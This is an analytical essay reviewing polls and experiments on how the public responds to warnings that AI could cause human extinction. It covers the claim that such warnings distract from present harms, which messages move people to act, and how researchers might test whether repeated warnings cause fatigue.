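Campaigners who worry about extinction might welcome the fight over data centers because it gets people to think about AI and distrust the companies behind it. There is some evidence for this, as opposition to data centers and unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk both rose during 2026. Concern about jobs also doesn't seem to reduce concern about losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

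The rise in both during 2026 could have a common cause, such as faster progress in AI or more news about it. Ratings also let people endorse every item. The Argument's poll, which made voters choose, suggests that the people who put AI first are mostly thinking of something other than extinction. Of the 6 percent of voters who put AI first, only about a third (2 percent of all voters) thought extinction was likely, compared with 27 percent of voters overall. The group is so small that this difference may be due to chance.

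A better test would follow residents of towns that voted on data centers. Researchers could ask them, before the campaign and a year after it, to name the most likely causes of human extinction, and compare their answers with those from similar towns where nobody had proposed a data center. Residents of the towns that voted should become more likely to name AI if local anger spreads to AI in general, and less likely if it replaces concern about extinction. The effect could also depend on whether opponents defeated the project, since those who did may feel they have done their part, like the farmers who took one precaution against climate change and stopped.

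The campaign against nuclear testing is a discouraging precedent. Fallout made nuclear weapons a local problem and drew attention to the larger danger of nuclear war for several years, but public interest in that danger collapsed once the tests moved underground. Something similar could happen if legislators made AI companies build their own power plants and keep data centers away from houses. Many of the people who voted in November would have what they wanted, and the companies could keep training more powerful models elsewhere.

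## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning about AI by giving different messages to randomly assigned groups. Comparing polls over time can't do this, because prices, politics and AI itself all change between one poll and the next. Experiments have tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI is already causing, and which messages make people willing to act.

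### The charge of distraction

Critics of the extinction warnings often complain that they push aside AI's present risks, such as biased decisions, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. In June 2023, the month after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers that editorial.

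*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collected several versions of the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, thought the warnings were a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. David Thorstad, a philosopher, argued that companies use the subject to look responsible and politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

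These critics are mostly describing competition for news coverage, money and lawmakers' time, rather than for an individual's worry. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, talk of extinction distracts from today's harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, and turns public debate and legislation toward the future.

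Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for the causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. The critics therefore haven't proved their case, though they could still be right. Risto Uuk, a co-author, has a stake in the dispute because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

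### Does reading about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint as it applies to individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to match the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

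Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. Not every study included every question.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
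| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, could be chance |

These conclusions account for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

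The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, but didn't consistently change their views on present harms. This counts against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry about AI, since concern about bias and job loss would then have fallen. In Study 1 that concern rose, much as worry about the climate sometimes rose with worry about COVID-19.

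The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points. Study 3 used the same question and found a slight increase. Its published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the result is still consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points.

These questions were about what AI might do and how much it would matter, not quite how worried people felt. Participants also read the headlines only once, and someone who reads about extinction every day for a year might respond differently. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate need not be limited to one or the other.

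*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing this study to say that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong, because a hearing on extinction can replace a hearing on bias even if voters remain just as concerned about both.

### News space, money and lawmakers' time

Government actions after the warnings of spring 2023 provide some evidence about this. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said existing international and national efforts were the best place to address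 present harms.

Campaigners against present harms did not seem to lose funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which opposes biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on such work.

People also searched Google more for algorithmic bias and copyright after the warnings. But after adjusting for general interest in AI, searches for copyright tended to be lower when searches about existential risk were higher.

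None of this shows how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. ChatGPT made almost everything about AI more newsworthy, so attention to present harms could have grown even if the warnings diverted some of it.

Kayser-Bril argues that present harms did lose out to warnings of extinction. Documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement on extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act, a law that covers present problems such as discrimination.

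Von der Leyen's remarks show that a politician can take extinction seriously and still favor self-regulation. They don't show that fear of extinction weakened the law, because European companies had also complained about what the law would cost them, which would be reason enough for a politician to reconsider.

Better evidence would come from counting hearings and front-page stories before and after each burst of warnings. Hilgartner and Bosk pointed out that space for both is limited, so a hearing about extinction has to replace something else. It might replace a hearing on farm subsidies rather than one on biased algorithms, much as posts about the Iran war mostly displaced posts about other politics on Bluesky.

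### Newcomers and people who had heard it before

Warnings may raise concern mainly among people who are new to them. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 50 minutes answering questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised common counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

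Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The table excludes one person who had not heard the arguments before.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
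| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was very unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. The event had no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an author make his case in person.

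The people who had heard the most about the subject generally changed their estimates the least, which looks like habituation. A simpler explanation is that they had already taken the arguments into account, but then they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were unusually worried to begin with, or perhaps the effect of earlier warnings had worn off. A survey a few months later could have shown whether the newcomers' increase lasted.

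Other evidence on people who know the subject is also weak. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

A pilot study in *Effective AI Outreach* reported much bigger effects. After an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79 percent of participants said they had become more concerned, and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are probably too high, because participants judged their own change just after reading something meant to change them.

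### Which messages make people willing to act?

Even a large rise in concern is of limited use to campaigners if nobody acts on it. The British research organization Social Change Lab calls this a "mobilization gap" in the Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Majorities already support stronger regulation, but few people join campaigns for it.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI risk would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs and children did best.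 Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, but they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Forcing people to choose between messages is a good way to rank them but a poor way to find out whether any of them works, because one of the 18 would have come last even if all of them had made people eager to protest. Participants also didn't have to sign or write anything. Three messages are too few to represent a theme reliably, and the mental health theme scored lower largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real.

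The researchers are advocates who want to mobilize the public, and they presented the test as support for their argument that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. They give three reasons why the prospect of extinction doesn't move people: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives.

Avoidance of death can't be the whole explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Trippenbach and colleagues also try to explain why *The Day After* was an exception, suggesting that many viewers in 1983 could relate the film to memories of the Second World War. But the film was less of an exception than they suppose, because it changed few minds about policy and its effect on salience faded within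 weeks.

Extinction may be a weak theme partly because it has no particular victim for people to picture. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, the most compelling of several stories about AI risk was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports, so people can evidently find a danger vivid even if it hasn't happened.

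Social Change Lab's own trial, in March 2026, also found that extinction was the weakest theme. In this preregistered randomized experiment, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI. The researchers used an index to compare how willing each harm made people to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative and are not percentages of people willing to act.

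More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some did more than say they would act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this doesn't prove that making people angrier would make them act, because people who are already inclined to campaign may get angry more easily. People were also more willing to act when a harm was happening now or threatened others they felt responsible for.

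Concern about a harm was a poor guide to people's willingness to act on it. Social Change Lab's research found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare but most willing to act on environmental damage. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported the finding about concern and inferred from it that warfare was the most likely to provoke protest.

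The American and British results were similar for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in the United States and had only a middling score in Britain. The researchers also tested different messages. American participants did not see one about the environment, and the British trial had no separate theme for children. The harm that ranked first in each study was therefore only the most effective of those tested.

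People rank extinction last even though they think preventing it is important. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority and thought it deserved far more of society's resources. The median American participant estimated a 5 percent chance of human extinction this century.

People may doubt that signing a petition would help. The antinuclear activists of the 1980s were unusual in thinking that citizens could prevent a war. To test this explanation, researchers could give all participants the same message about extinction but tell only half about a policy that experts expect to reduce the risk. If people don't act because they feel powerless, those who heard about the policy should be much more willing to act.

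### Alarm, sharing and effort

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and measured both easy actions and actions that took more effort. One of the 11 was meant to provoke negative emotions. A control group read a passage of literature.

Participants then said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. They could also do a tedious task in which they searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each page they completed paid for a real tree, up to eight trees per participant.

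An alarming message that provoked negative emotions increased willingness to share by 12.1 percent, more than anything else the researchers tried. But no message increased tree planting, and four, including the alarming one, seemed to reduce it. Those four also took the longest, so people may have lost patience with the survey rather than interest in the climate. When the researchers adjusted for the time each message took, five others did increase tree planting, but the alarming one still did not.

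If the same is true of AI, alarm could help a warning like Jacob Coxon's reach a huge audience without getting many people to do anything harder than sharing a post, such as attending a planning meeting. The comparison is imperfect because the climate participants already believed strongly in climate change, at about 86 on a 100-point scale. Many people are hearing for the first time that AI could cause extinction, so an alarming message may teach them something as well as frighten them.

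*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* compared many climate messages and found that some motivated people to act, but telling people their carbon footprint did not.

### No test of repeated warnings

A direct test of fatigue would expose people to warnings repeatedly over weeks or months, and none of these studies did. Hoes and Gilardi excluded anyone who had taken part in one of their earlier experiments. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, people saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 ÷ 18), but all in one sitting. If they had grown equally tired of all 18 messages, the ranking would have stayed the same.

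The effect of a single message is weak evidence of the effect of many. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, which describes an experiment on news about British protests, reports that one article had a small effect. It suggests that such effects might add up to a large one over many articles, or that each might fade too quickly to accumulate.

To test whether repeated warnings cause fatigue, researchers could send one group a warning about AI every week for six months and another group unrelated news, then show a new warning to a random half of each group. Suppose the new warning raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.25 points, as in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 3, among those who had received unrelated news, but by only 0.10 points among those who had received weekly warnings. The 0.15-point difference would be evidence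 of fatigue, unless the weekly warnings had already pushed many ratings to the top of the scale.

If ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, the researchers would need about 5,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. This is about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. With more participants, the researchers could also test for habituation by comparing a familiar warning with a reworded one.

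Keeping participants for six months would be harder than recruiting them. The most fatigued would probably drop out first, so the researchers would have to record who stopped reading and when, as well as what the remaining participants said.
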